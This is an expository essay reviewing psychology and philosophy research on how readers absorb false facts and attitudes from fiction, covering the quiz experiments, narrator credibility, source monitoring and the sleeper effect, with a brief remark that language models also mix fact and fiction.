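# How Fiction and Imagination Leak into Human Belief, with a Comparison to Language Models

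## What does it mean for fiction or imagination to leak into belief?

People sometimes form false beliefs about the real world from stories they know are fiction or events they know they are only imagining. They can also acquire memories, feelings and habits that normally come only from real events.

For example, someone reads a short story in which a character talks of one day crossing the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean. A little later, the same person takes a general knowledge quiz and answers "the Atlantic" to a question about the largest ocean. The right answer is the Pacific, and the reader knew all along that the story was fiction. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports similar experiments, in which subjects read short stories containing information about the real world and answered questions after a short delay.

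Such slips are exceptions. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) points out that people generally remember whether they encountered information as fact or fiction and behave accordingly, and that anyone who regularly confused the two would have trouble understanding the world or acting in it. Philosophers and psychologists have both studied the exceptions, though largely in isolation from each other, as *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011) observed. The vocabulary comes from both fields and needs some clarification.

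### Quarantine and contagion

Two of the main terms, quarantining and mirroring, come from the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler. In *On the relation between pretense and belief*, Gendler (2003) describes a small child having a pretend tea party. When the child "spills" pretend tea, she does not expect the real table to get wet. Gendler calls this quarantining, meaning that the child treats events in the game as having effects only there and does not let what she pretends guide her actions in the real world. But if she upends the teapot over the table, she does expect the table to become wet within the game. This is mirroring, in which the child uses how the real world behaves to work out whatever nobody has specified about the imagined one.

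From here on, quarantine means keeping what one imagines, pretends or reads as fiction from affecting what one believes and does outside the fiction. Mirroring is a large part of why it is needed. A child who uses knowledge of real tea to reason about pretend tea makes much the same inferences about both, and some philosophers hold that belief and imagination share a single representational format. Something else must then keep them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) gives two main candidates. One is the norm that belief, unlike imagination, aims at truth. The other is a difference in their effects. For example, a man who believes that his trousers are on fire will typically pour water on himself, but one who merely imagines it will not.

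*Imaginative contagion* (Gendler, 2006) named the opposite case, in which merely imagining or pretending something has effects that one would expect only from perceiving or believing it. Gendler's examples involve visual imagery, motor imagery, emotions about fiction and social priming (changes in people's behaviour after a social type or situation is brought to mind). She suggested that contagion is more common than philosophers had recognised. A reply, *Belief and pretense* (Blaauw, 2006), described the consequences as "doxastic or doxastic-like", meaning beliefs or something close to beliefs. The qualification is sensible because many of the effects of imagination are not clearly beliefs.

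Leakage is a narrower idea than contagion. It occurs when fictional, pretended or retracted content affects sincere belief, memory, feeling or action in a way that the content's known status should have prevented. The term therefore implies a fault, while "contagion" only describes what happens.

Exposure therapy offers an example of contagion that is hard to see as a failure. *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (Rivadulla-Duró, 2025) reviews evidence that people with a phobia of dogs become less afraid after picturing harmless meetings with dogs, although they know throughout that they are only picturing them. This is contagion by Gendler's definition, because we would expect only real meetings to teach someone that dogs are safe, yet it is the result the patient came to the clinic for. Rivadulla-Duró argues that such effects come from the normal functioning of the mind and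 are not errors or anomalies. Even if that is right, it does not settle whether a given effect is leakage, because a mind that is working normally can still form a false belief.

A frame is any cue that lets a person recognize that nobody is asserting the content as true, such as a fiction label on a book cover, a disclaimer, a theatre stage or an instruction to pretend. Gander and colleagues note that such cues are available to help while someone reads or watches, but are usually absent when the person later remembers part of the content.

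### Five things that can leak

Factual beliefs are the easiest to study, because there is a right answer to compare them with. The reader's mistake is to accept a claim about the real world when its only support is a story they know is fiction. Philosophers disagree over what this implies about the nature of belief. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti (2017), in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, argue that such cases are a problem for the theory that belief by nature aims at truth, since readers form these beliefs even after a warning that the narrative may contain falsehoods. A defender of the theory could deny that the readers' new attitudes are beliefs. A wrong quiz answer does not settle whether they are, since a person may write down whatever comes to mind first, without much conviction. Steglich-Petersen, in *Fictional Persuasion and the Nature of Belief*, judges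 the threat to the theory benign.

There is often no correct answer against which to check an attitude, so a change in attitude counts as leakage because of how it came about, whichever direction the attitude moved. Liao and Gendler describe a study in which people read a short story about a gay man who meets with homophobia when he returns to his old college fraternity. Readers who felt more absorbed in the story agreed more strongly that people in fraternities are homophobic. They may well have been right. If they made a mistake, it was to treat one invented evening as a sample of real ones. Changes that most people would welcome can be leakage too. In experiments that Rivadulla-Duró reviews, young people who imagined a pleasant meeting with an older person afterwards showed less bias against older people, though they had learned nothing new about anyone.

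Fiction can leak into belief through a memory error in which a person remembers the content but loses track of where it came from. Gander and colleagues give the example of someone who misremembers a terrorist attack in a spy novel as a real one. This can also happen with imagined events. After imagining a childhood event, people may become more confident that it took place, an effect psychologists call imagination inflation. These are the least disputable cases of leakage because the event either happened or it did not.

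Emotions are much harder to judge. A viewer frightened by a film monster may not be making an error. Kendall Walton defended the view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that only belief produces genuine emotion toward real things, so the viewer feels something other than ordinary fear. Many of his opponents deny that an emotion needs a belief behind it. Under both views, the viewer can react this way without believing in the monster, so the reaction by itself is not evidence of a breach in quarantine. The case for leakage is stronger when the feeling outlasts the film and attaches to real things, as when a person dreads dark places for weeks after a horror film.

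A similar distinction applies to actions. A child who lifts an empty cup to her lips at a pretend tea party is acting within the game, so nothing has leaked, regardless of how one settles the dispute over whether imagination or belief motivates her. But someone who imagines a monster in a closet and then hesitates to open the door would sincerely deny that there is a monster. Here imagination has leaked into action but not into belief, so a researcher who asked only about beliefs would miss the leak.

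### Learning from fiction without leakage

Realistic fiction is full of true background, and readers are right to believe some of it. People learn about tea-drinking in nineteenth-century Russia from Dostoyevsky and about Tudor politics from Hilary Mantel. In an earlier paper, Gendler distinguished two ways readers learn from stories. A story can be a "clearinghouse" for facts that the author knowingly put into it, which readers accept much as they accept what other people tell them. It can also be a "factory", where readers come to see something by thinking the story through, as they might learn from a model.

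The clearinghouse route is the one that matters for the Atlantic. *Fiction as a defeater* (Stokke, 2025) examines it with a sentence from A. S. Byatt's novel *The Children's Book*, which dates the Fabian Society's break from a group called the Fellowship of the New Life to 1884. The date is correct because Byatt followed the historical evidence, and she would have written 1885 if the break had happened then. Stokke argues that a reader who has only the novel as evidence is still not justified in believing the date, because a work's fictional status is a defeater, something that takes away a person's justification for a belief. It removes the usual reason to think the sentence is true, without giving a reason to think it is false. Other evidence can restore the justification. A reader who knows that the Fabians existed and that Byatt was writing a historical novel may come to know the date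 from the book, while a reader of *Abraham Lincoln, Vampire Hunter* has to be more selective about which sentences to believe.

Friend (2023), in *Fiction, Belief and Understanding*, is more relaxed about fiction as a source. She proposes the Reality Assumption, that everything that holds in the real world also holds in the story unless something about the work excludes it. The exclusions are local, so a reader of a vampire novel accepts vampires but still assumes that the blood they drink is ordinary human blood. The assumption governs how readers bring knowledge into a story, but Friend also thinks that learning facts from stories is an ordinary part of appreciating them. She rejects any theory of fiction that draws an epistemic line between fiction and non-fiction, as Stokke's does. They disagree about whether a reader needs special grounds for trusting a novel, but mostly agree that people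 learn from good historical novels.

If the person who wrote "the Atlantic" had learned at school that the Pacific is the largest ocean, they let a fictional character's remark override much better evidence, and that is leakage on any account. If they had no idea which ocean was largest, the case is less clear. Stokke's principle still counts against them, unless they had some reason to trust the author's geography. On a more trusting view, they made a reasonable guess, since realistic stories usually keep to real geography, and they got it wrong because an experimenter had altered the text. Some of the readers' errors that experiments record are probably of this forgivable kind.

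### Fiction, lies and retracted claims

Gander and colleagues define fictional information by what they call decoupling, which means that nobody intends the content to be checked against the real world and it does not matter whether it is true there. A murder invented by a novelist is one example. The definition excludes lies and fake news, which are about the real world, and also idealised scientific models. It includes content that is not part of a story, such as a unicorn, and content that people imagine themselves, such as a daydream.

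Content leaks into belief, in the sense used here, only if the person remembering it knew that it should not be taken as true. On the usual account, Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* convinced many listeners that Martians were invading. This was not leakage, because those listeners did not realise they were hearing fiction. Believing a lie is not leakage either, because nothing has told the person to withhold belief. A retracted claim is first asserted as true and later withdrawn, and leakage occurs if the hearer understands the retraction but goes on using the claim anyway.

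Most stories mix fact and fiction. Gander and colleagues treat a novel as a hierarchy in which each event, character or characteristic may be factual or fictional, however the book is labeled. The remark about the Atlantic doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the speaker is invented, the ocean is real, and the statement about it is false. This mixture is part of why the remark is a good test, since the fiction label applies to the whole story and readers can't use it to tell which sentences are accurate.

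### The leakage rate

To say how much leaks, one needs to know how many people would have given the false answer anyway. The leakage rate is a difference between two proportions:

leakage rate = P(false answer after misleading text) − P(false answer after neutral text)

P is the probability that a reader gives the specific false answer in the misleading text. In the ocean example, the character wants to cross "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean" in the misleading version and "the world's largest ocean" in the neutral one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 30 readers in 100 answer "the Atlantic" after the misleading version and 8 in 100 do so after the neutral one. The leakage rate is the difference, 22 percentage points. Without the neutral group, we would attribute all 30 answers to the story, including those from readers who guessed or already believed the Atlantic was the largest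 ocean.

The neutral text has to be the same story with only the claim left out. A group that read nothing would differ from the misled group in other ways too, such as not having just thought about oceans. A version naming the Pacific wouldn't work as a baseline either, because it teaches the right answer. Its readers would give fewer false answers than they would have given on their own, which would make the misleading story's effect look larger than it was.

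The rate does not show whether the story filled a gap or overrode something the reader knew. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs each person's earlier answers. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues collected these by asking participants the questions two weeks before the reading. Attitudes and emotions are usually measured with ratings instead, but the comparison works the same way.

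Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that mixes fact with fiction. *Taking the unreal seriously* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) noted that the models do not always separate the two. Whether it is strange for a model to absorb a claim marked as invented depends on how often people do the same.

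## How often do readers pick up false facts from stories?

In the first experiment of *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (2023), students who had read a false fact in a short story repeated it on a quiz a few minutes later 36.5% of the time. When the story left the fact out, they gave the same wrong answer 4.6% of the time. The difference, or leakage rate, was about 32 percentage points. Many other experiments have found a similar effect, but its size depends on which facts the experimenters choose and how they ask about them.

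### The standard experiment

The experimenters start with general-knowledge questions that are normed, meaning that earlier researchers tested them on large groups to learn roughly what share of people can answer each one. For each question, the experimenters choose a plausible wrong answer. They then write three versions of a character's sentence: a misleading one that gives the wrong answer, a neutral one that gives neither answer, and an accurate one that gives the right answer.

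Each story includes about a dozen of these sentences, some in each form. The experimenters vary which form of each sentence a reader sees, so that every fact appears equally often in all three forms across all readers. Otherwise the facts behind the hardest questions might happen to appear in the misleading form, and readers would do badly on those questions regardless of the story.

After reading, people spend about five minutes on an unrelated task, such as putting the digits of 42801 in order. This clears the story's wording from working memory, which holds what someone is thinking about at the moment. They then take a quiz that mixes questions about the story's facts with questions on unrelated subjects. They write in their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and researchers ask them to leave a question blank rather than guess.

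Because of that last instruction, someone who has no idea which ocean is largest can leave the question blank without penalty. Students in the 2023 experiment left about 42% of the questions blank, so few of their false answers are likely to have been wild guesses.

Later researchers adopted the method of Marsh, Meade and Roediger and often reused their facts. *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* cites a dozen papers, several with Marsh as an author, in which readers reproduced errors from texts they had just read. There is now little doubt that the effect exists.

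### Reliable and unreliable narrators

In the 2023 experiment, 72 undergraduates each read two stories, "The Doctor Game" and "Ocean Voyage", with 12 facts in each. Across the two stories, each student read eight sentences of each form. The table shows their answers afterwards, and its last column covers the answers not counted in the first two.

| Form of the sentence | The false answer | The right answer | Blank or some other wrong answer |
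|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.5% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| Neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% | 64.8% |
| Misleading | 36.5% | 21.2% | 42.3% |

A typical reader repeated about three of the eight false facts. With eight neutral sentences, there was only about one such error for every three readers.

Setting aside answers they would have given anyway, the students learned the errors about as readily as the facts, as one would expect if they were checking neither. Accurate sentences produced the right answer in about 30% of the cases where readers would otherwise have missed it, and misleading sentences produced the false answer in about 33% of the cases where readers would otherwise have given something else. The raw increases were further apart, at 21 points for right answers and 32 for false ones, because 31% of the answers were right without any help, which left fewer for the accurate sentences to change.

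The experimenters were mainly interested in who tells the story. Both stories had a first-person narrator, and the experimenters wrote a reliable and an unreliable version of each. The reliable narrator was responsible and serious and had an excellent memory. The unreliable narrator was forgetful and undependable, and admitted to having barely paid attention in high school. Every student read one story with a reliable narrator and one with an unreliable narrator.

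Students gave the false answer 40.6% of the time when a reliable narrator had supplied it and 32.3% of the time when an unreliable one had. If the narrator's reliability made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Students noticed the difference between the narrators, rating their trust in the reliable ones at 4.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and in the unreliable ones at 3.6. But after subtracting the 4.6% baseline, the leakage rate was about 36 points with a reliable narrator and 28 with an unreliable one, so unreliability removed less than a quarter of it.

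Most of the gap came from "The Doctor Game", where readers gave 13.9 points more false answers with the reliable narrator than with the unreliable one. In "Ocean Voyage" the difference was 2.8 points. The researchers had too little data to test this contrast properly, but they offered a sensible explanation. The narrator of "The Doctor Game" is either a strong medical student or a careless one, so her reliability bears directly on whether she knows her facts. The narrator of "Ocean Voyage" is either thoughtful and kind or odd, and an odd person may still know a lot about boats.

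For the second experiment they therefore wrote a new story in which only the narrator's expertise varied. The narrator, Wanda, has an excellent memory and does all her optional reading in one version, and has a poor memory and tends to invent details in the other. A full page about her came before the story, and she kept reminding readers of her strengths or failings. Fifty-two students each read one version. They repeated 53.4% of the errors after reading the credible Wanda and 39.4% after reading the less credible one. They also gave the right answer more often when the error came from the less credible Wanda (25.1% of the time, against 13.2%), so some of them were evidently relying on what they already knew.

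The second experiment had no neutral sentences, so its leakage rate can only be estimated. Students gave the false answer 2.2% of the time after accurate sentences, which is a little too low to use as a baseline. In the first experiment, the rates after accurate and neutral sentences differed by only about one percentage point. If the same was true in the second, the leakage rate was somewhat over 40 percentage points for the two narrators together.

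In the first two experiments, students had as much time as they wanted, and some may have worked out what the researchers were testing. The third experiment gave students less time to reflect. A group of 105 students read Wanda's story on a screen, one line at a time, and could not turn back. They then judged statements such as "The world's largest ocean is the Atlantic" true or false as quickly as they could, taking just under three seconds on average. They accepted 70.9% of the false statements made by the credible Wanda and 57.6% of those made by the less credible Wanda. They had read the misleading lines at about the same speed as the accurate ones, so there was no sign that the errors made them stop to think.

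Much of the difference between those acceptance rates and the 36.5% in the first experiment comes from the form of the test. A true-or-false question doesn't allow a blank answer, and people who don't know will often say "true". Students accepted 42% of false statements on subjects the story hadn't covered, compared with 64% of the story's false statements overall. This 22-point difference is only a rough counterpart to the leakage rate, because the two sets of statements concern different facts.

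Although Wanda's expertise is fictional, it is a reasonable cue to whether her author intends her statements to be accurate. A writer has a reason to get the facts right when the narrator is an expert, but may well intend some errors when the narrator is careless. The students seem to have responded to something like this cue, though too weakly to keep out most of the unreliable narrator's errors.

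### Why 32 points is not a general figure

The first experiment tested plausible errors about things that most of the students did not know. After reading neutral sentences, they answered only 31% of the questions correctly, so a story could often supply an answer they lacked. *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* attributes its high rates partly to this plausibility, and cites evidence that readers rely more on errors close to the truth, such as calling an inability to sleep "narcolepsy". Implausible errors, such as calling the Baltic the world's largest ocean, would presumably mislead very few people.

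The stories were also unusual as fiction. They packed a dozen checkable facts into a short text, and the researchers conceded that Wanda's story was bland compared with a real novel. These differences could bias the result in either direction. A more absorbing book might make its readers less critical, but it would also give them much else to remember. Multiplying the number of errors in a novel by 32% is therefore not a valid way to estimate how many false beliefs its readers will take away.

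All the participants in the narrator experiments were undergraduates participating for course credit. Results may well differ in other groups. Age at least seems to matter, since Fazio and Marsh (2008) found that among children in their early school years, only the older ones repeated a story's errors.

Students took the quiz within minutes of reading the story, so they could easily have suspected that the two were connected. Some may have written "the Atlantic" because they assumed the researchers wanted the story's answer. A longer delay would make that assumption less likely, but it would also give people time to forget where they had read the claim. Appel and Richter, who studied broader claims, found that a story's influence had grown after two weeks.

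### Readers who already knew the answer

In the table above, misleading sentences raised false answers by 31.9 points compared with neutral ones. Right answers fell by 9.4 points, and blanks and other wrong answers fell by 22.5. On the simplest reading, roughly 70% of the extra false answers filled a gap in readers' knowledge and about 30% replaced a right answer.

*Learning errors from fiction* (2006) found that students warned to expect mistakes relied on the stories just as much as students who weren't warned, which makes it harder to defend their trust in a realistic story to fill gaps in their knowledge. The errors filled gaps more often than they replaced right answers, but mainly because there were more gaps to fill. The misleading sentences displaced 9.4 of every 30.6 right answers and 22.5 of every 64.8 blanks and other wrong answers, about a third of each, so knowing the answer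 seems to have hardly protected the students at all.

That calculation compares group averages, so it can't show whether a person's knowledge of a particular fact changed. Fazio and colleagues could track this because they had tested each participant two weeks before the reading and recorded the participant's confidence in each answer. Participants then read stories containing errors, such as a statement that Franklin invented the light bulb, and took a second test.

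People repeated the stories' errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly. The misleading stories added about as many errors on facts people had known as on facts they had not known, though the total number of wrong answers was not necessarily the same. This is surprising, since one would expect someone who knows about Edison to be much harder to mislead about the light bulb than someone who has never heard of him.

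Lucky guesses could explain part of the effect on low-confidence answers, because people who had guessed the right answer earlier had no real knowledge for the story to override. Luck is a poor explanation for the rest, because Fazio and colleagues found the effect even where people had given the right answer with the highest level of confidence.

A better objection is that a wrong answer on the second test does not show that the person had forgotten the right one. They may remember both names, and "Franklin" may come to mind first because it is more recent. A later set of experiments, *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, gives this some support. Participants studied questions with the right answers either a few minutes or a week before reading misleading stories, and recent study protected them against the errors. In two further experiments, participants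 had to recall the answers from memory before reading, but this did not protect them. This is a little puzzling, because recalling a fact usually strengthens memory for it. Still, the benefit of recent study suggests that how fresh the knowledge is matters more than whether a person has it at all.

People also fail to use what they know when no story is involved. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who answered distorted questions like this could pick up errors from them, and that prior knowledge did not prevent it.

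If people fail to catch errors in questions as well as in stories, some of the leakage from fiction may come from a general habit of not checking incidental details. The narrator experiments cannot separate that habit from a failure to treat fiction as fiction, because none of their readers saw the same false sentences in a text presented as factual. The 32 points measure how much readers picked up despite the fiction label, but without that comparison we cannot tell how much the label reduced the leakage.

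### Broader claims about the world

Many people don't know which ocean is largest, so a story that names the wrong one can fill a gap in their knowledge. Hardly anyone is unsure whether brushing one's teeth is a good idea. Experiments with claims of that sort therefore test whether stories can lead readers toward a claim that nearly everyone would reject.

In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, Gerrig and Prentice (1991) had people read stories that contained either true or untrue versions of general assertions. For example, mental illnesses were contagious in one version and not in the other. They then asked readers whether the corresponding statements were true in the real world and timed their answers. Readers took longer when the story had contained the untrue version.

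If readers kept the contents of a story entirely separate from their other knowledge, a character's opinion about teeth should not affect how quickly they answered a question about real ones. A slower answer, even a correct one, suggests that the character's opinion also came to mind and that the reader had to set it aside. In this sense, the fictional claim had become part of the information that people consult about the real world.

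In a second experiment, however, readers also kept some fictional information separate from their knowledge of the real world. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that readers form "hybrid representations", in which story details, such as where characters live and what happens to them, remain largely tied to the story, while general claims mix more freely with what the reader already believes. This is plausible, because a character's address is of no use outside the story, whereas a claim about mental illness applies everywhere if it is true. On this view, the remark about the Atlantic counts as a general claim and can mix with readers' beliefs, even though a fictional character makes it.

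Response times cannot show that anyone came to believe the claims. A person who hesitates before correctly answering that mental illness is not contagious has been affected by the story but not misled by it. In 1997, Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis tested belief more directly by measuring how far readers agreed with such claims. Students read stories set either at their own university or at another one. In conversation, the characters made weak, unsupported claims, including that aerobic exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Reading the stories made students more inclined to accept the claims, even blatantly false ones, but only when the story was set at the other university.

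An intuitive explanation for that limit is that students reading about their own campus can compare the story with what they know, and once they start checking, they may also check the characters' opinions about exercise. If this were right, fiction would mislead readers most about places they had never seen.

The limit did not replicate well. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, ran three exact replications of the experiment. Each time, students who had read an assertion in a story became more accepting of it, but the story's location did not have the effect it had in the original study. To find out why, the researchers also measured how closely students scrutinised the stories and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking (their "need for cognition").

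The main effect is fairly secure, and there is little reason to rely on a familiar setting to protect readers from false facts. A familiar setting might still sometimes help. Detecting that a condition changes the size of an effect generally takes more participants than detecting the effect itself, so the three failed replications could reflect either small samples or a false original finding.

A shift in agreement is also harder to interpret than a wrong answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that students rate the claim about exercise at 2 on a nine-point scale without the story and at 3 after it. The story has had a measurable influence, but a student who chooses 3 still thinks the claim is false. Such a result can't be converted into a leakage rate, because no particular student has gone from rejecting the claim to believing it. The quiz experiments, by contrast, record definite errors,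 but mostly about matters on which the participants had no strong opinion beforehand.

### Are the wrong answers beliefs?

Because students could leave an answer blank, it is less likely, though still possible, that they just wrote the first name that came to mind. But people can be sure enough of an answer to write it on a quiz without being willing to bet on it, and the students in the narrator experiments lost nothing by being wrong.

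Some evidence suggests that readers were doing more than reporting the first answer they thought of. *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* cites a finding that readers are generally more confident in their judgments about a claim if they have met it in a story, whether or not the claim is accurate. If the story only supplied a convenient answer, there would be no obvious reason for their confidence to rise.

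Barber, Rajaram and Marsh (2008) had participants read stories that contained correct and misleading information and take general-knowledge tests, some immediately and some after a delay. For each answer, participants indicated whether they remembered learning it, just knew it or merely found it familiar. People who remember an answer from the story may only be reporting what the story contained, but that explanation is less plausible when they "just know" the answer.

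After two days, answers that came from the stories had shifted from "remembered" toward "just known". Repeated testing weakened the shift, perhaps because it gave people more chances to recall where an answer came from. The pattern was much the same for correct and misleading information, so a learned error did not feel noticeably different from a learned fact. Two days after reading that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, some of these readers would probably have given that answer and labeled it "just known", though the label does not prove a settled belief.

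## Why do people believe a claim they remember reading in a story?

Readers in the quiz experiments probably make some of their errors because they forget where they got the answer. They remember the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, forget the story, and assume that they learned it somewhere reliable. But forgetting can't explain all the errors, because readers often give the false answer a few minutes after finishing the story, when they still know that the story contained it.

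### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the framework behind the idea that people lose track of sources. Source monitoring means working out where a remembered piece of information came from. According to the framework, memories are not directly labelled with their source, so people infer it from what the memory is like. *Monitoring what is real* says they use details of time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of what they were thinking at the time. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio.

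People also guess where they read a claim by considering which source is most plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who decide they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it matches the paper's politics. This is a sensible way to guess, but it fails whenever a statement is unusual for its source.

Neither kind of inference works well for fiction. Sentences in novels and encyclopedias are both print on a page, so memories of them may have much the same qualities. Gander and colleagues review studies in which people read similar stories labeled as either fact or fiction. Their later memories hardly differed between the two labels in clarity, visual detail or imagery. Reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined, doesn't help much either, since the reader did see the sentence.

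Judging a claim's source by plausibility can make people more likely to mistake fiction for fact. People learn most of what they know about oceans from school and atlases, so someone who remembers a claim about the largest ocean but not its source has good reason to think it came from a classroom. The framework therefore predicts that realistic claims will leak into belief more easily than fantastic ones, and that leakage will become more likely as people forget reading the story.

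### The illusion of prior knowledge

Marsh and colleagues studied whether people used false information from stories and whether they knew they were using it. They ran three experiments and did some of the testing a week after participants read the stories. Participants reported whether an answer had been in the stories and whether they had known it before the experiment.

People who gave false answers were generally aware that they were using the stories, so the errors did not come only from forgetting the source. But reading a claim in a story also made people more likely to believe that they had already known it before reading the story. This was true even of false answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the stories, so it is very unlikely that many of them had learned those answers earlier.

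The readers correctly traced the answer to the story but also wrongly credited it to their earlier learning, which is a different source error from the one the simple explanation predicts. People who know that a claim comes only from a story have a reason to doubt it, but those who also seem to remember it from before will feel that the story merely confirmed something they knew, and so have no reason to ask whether its author was careful about geography.

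The illusion probably arises because the answer comes to mind so easily. Facts that people know well usually come to mind quickly, so it is reasonable to treat a quick answer as a sign of established knowledge. But an answer read ten minutes ago also comes quickly. If the reader doesn't allow for that, "the Atlantic" will feel like something they learned years ago.

Two other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. Reading the stories repeatedly increased their effect, and after a week the effect was strongest for facts people had already been tested on in the first session. Rereading a claim and producing it on a test should both make it easier to recall later. The second result also suggests that a specific wrong answer tends to fade without such practice.

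The readers knew why the answer was coming to mind, which is a difficulty for this explanation. *The Trajectory of Truth* discusses a similar explanation for the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a statement makes people more inclined to believe it. If the effect depends on ease of processing, it should shrink when people realise they have seen the statement before. The readers in the story experiments did realise this, yet the illusion remained. They may have allowed for the story's influence, but not enough. Or they may have thought they remembered the character's remark so well because they already knew it was true.

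Errors should also change differently over time depending on their cause. Answers are easiest to recall soon after reading, so errors caused by ease of recall should become less common as days pass. Errors caused by forgetting the source should become more common, as long as people still remember the claim. Experiments on delayed persuasion can help test these predictions, although most did not involve fiction.

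### The sleeper effect

In the 1940s, the psychologist Carl Hovland studied how a wartime film, *The Battle of Britain*, affected viewers' attitudes immediately and after a delay. He found that persuasion sometimes increased with time. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect and usually explain it by a discounting cue, which is a reason to disregard a message, such as an untrustworthy speaker. The cue weakens the message's influence at first, but later people remember the message without connecting it to the cue. Another explanation is that people forget the cue faster than the message.

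A reader's knowledge that a story is invented may act as a discounting cue, which is a reason to doubt its claims. If the cue's effect fades faster than the memory of a claim, a person might dismiss a character's medical opinion on the day they read it and half believe it a month later.

The sleeper effect appears only under certain conditions. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many experiments, found that persuasion increased over time when both the arguments and the discounting cue had a strong impact at the start. This makes sense, because a message can regain much influence only if its arguments are persuasive and the cue first suppressed their effect. The increase was also larger when people were more able or motivated to think about the message, and when the cue came after the message.

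Fiction meets these conditions poorly. Readers normally know that a book is a novel before they open it, and they seldom study a character's passing remarks the way they might study an argument. The quiz experiments also suggest that knowing a story is fiction has only a limited effect at the start, since readers absorb many of its errors within minutes, so there may be little suppressed influence left to emerge later.

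### Do false beliefs from stories grow stronger?

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested this directly using a German version of "The Kidnapping", a story from the earlier experiments on broad claims about the world. In it, a student's family and friends stage a mock kidnapping. Pilot readers all recognised the story as fiction but thought it didn't read quite like literature, so the researchers added a love story. The final 19-page text contained 16 assertions about the real world, eight true and eight false. There were two versions, and the assertions that were true in one were false in the other.

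Of the 81 participants, 58 read "The Kidnapping" and 23 read an excerpt from an unrelated novel as a baseline. Half of the participants rated their agreement with the relevant claims on a nine-point scale soon after reading, and the other half about two weeks later. A negative score meant that readers of the story endorsed the truth less strongly than readers of the excerpt.

When the story had made a false assertion about a topic, the average score was −0.34 soon after reading and −0.61 two weeks later. When the assertion was true, the averages were 0.00 and 0.15, neither reliably different from the baseline. The gap therefore grew from 0.34 to 0.76, a statistically significant increase.

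Appel and Richter concluded that the story's persuasive effect had grown, but their evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. More than a third of the growth in the gap came from the true assertions. They did not report a separate test of the change for false assertions. In a rough test based on their standard errors, the increase of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 15% of the time. The two averages also came from different people, so the experiment did not show any individual's belief becoming more mistaken.

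They also reported that readers became surer of their ratings. False assertions lowered readers' certainty by 0.21 points at first but by only 0.05 after two weeks. However, the difference in certainty between true and false assertions did not change reliably over time, so this result is even weaker.

The evidence that the story's influence lasted is much stronger. Two weeks after reading, people still endorsed the truth less than the baseline group did, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This lasting effect is a problem for the leading general theories of persuasion, under which a message has lasting effects only if people think carefully about its arguments, because readers of "The Kidnapping" had little reason to do that.

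Appel and Richter explain this partly by source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from. They suggest that readers absorbed in a story form vivid memories of its contents, rich in place, time and feeling, but reflect little in ways that would help them remember the source. Readers would then still remember the contents after forgetting that they came from fiction. In support, they cite Marsh and colleagues' finding that people attributed information to the stories less accurately after a week than they had at first.

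They acknowledge that their own experiment did not test this. They proposed reminding people of the story just before asking for their beliefs. If the growth disappeared, that would be good evidence that it came from forgetting the source. Growth alone would not be enough, because persuasion can also increase without an untrustworthy source to forget. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2016) describes such increases for weak messages from credible sources.

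### Later evidence on lasting effects

Later research offers stronger evidence that a story's effects on belief last than that they grow over time. Appel and Mara (2013) cite the 2007 experiment and further studies, but conclude only that the influence of fictional stories "can be quite durable".

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that measured persuasion immediately and again one day to six months later. They compared narrative messages, such as a film about a woman who goes for cancer screening, with non-narrative ones, such as a brochure about it. Narratives were slightly more persuasive at both times, by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 after the delay. The increase between the two is too small to distinguish from no change.

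The meta-analysis measured the advantage of stories over other messages, not the influence of stories alone, so it doesn't refute Appel and Richter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a film shifts attitudes by 5 points and a brochure by 3. If the shifts later fall to 3 and 1, the film's advantage is still 2 points, although its influence has fallen by almost half. Oschatz and Marker think the effects of both kinds of message probably fade together.

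The studies also differed from the Atlantic experiments in that all but two concerned health, and they included both fictional and non-fictional narratives. Stories had no reliable advantage in changing beliefs, as opposed to attitudes or intentions, at either time. Appel and Richter's experiment is among the 14, although its baseline group read part of a novel rather than a non-narrative message.

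In the meta-analysis, the advantage of narratives was smaller in measurements taken after longer delays, with a slope of −0.002, which is weak evidence that the advantage fades. Oschatz and Marker describe this slope as close to zero. But they recorded delays in days, so if the slope is per day, an extra 60 days would reduce the advantage by about 0.12, which is most of it. Different studies used different delays, so other differences between them could explain the trend. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the advantage grows over time.

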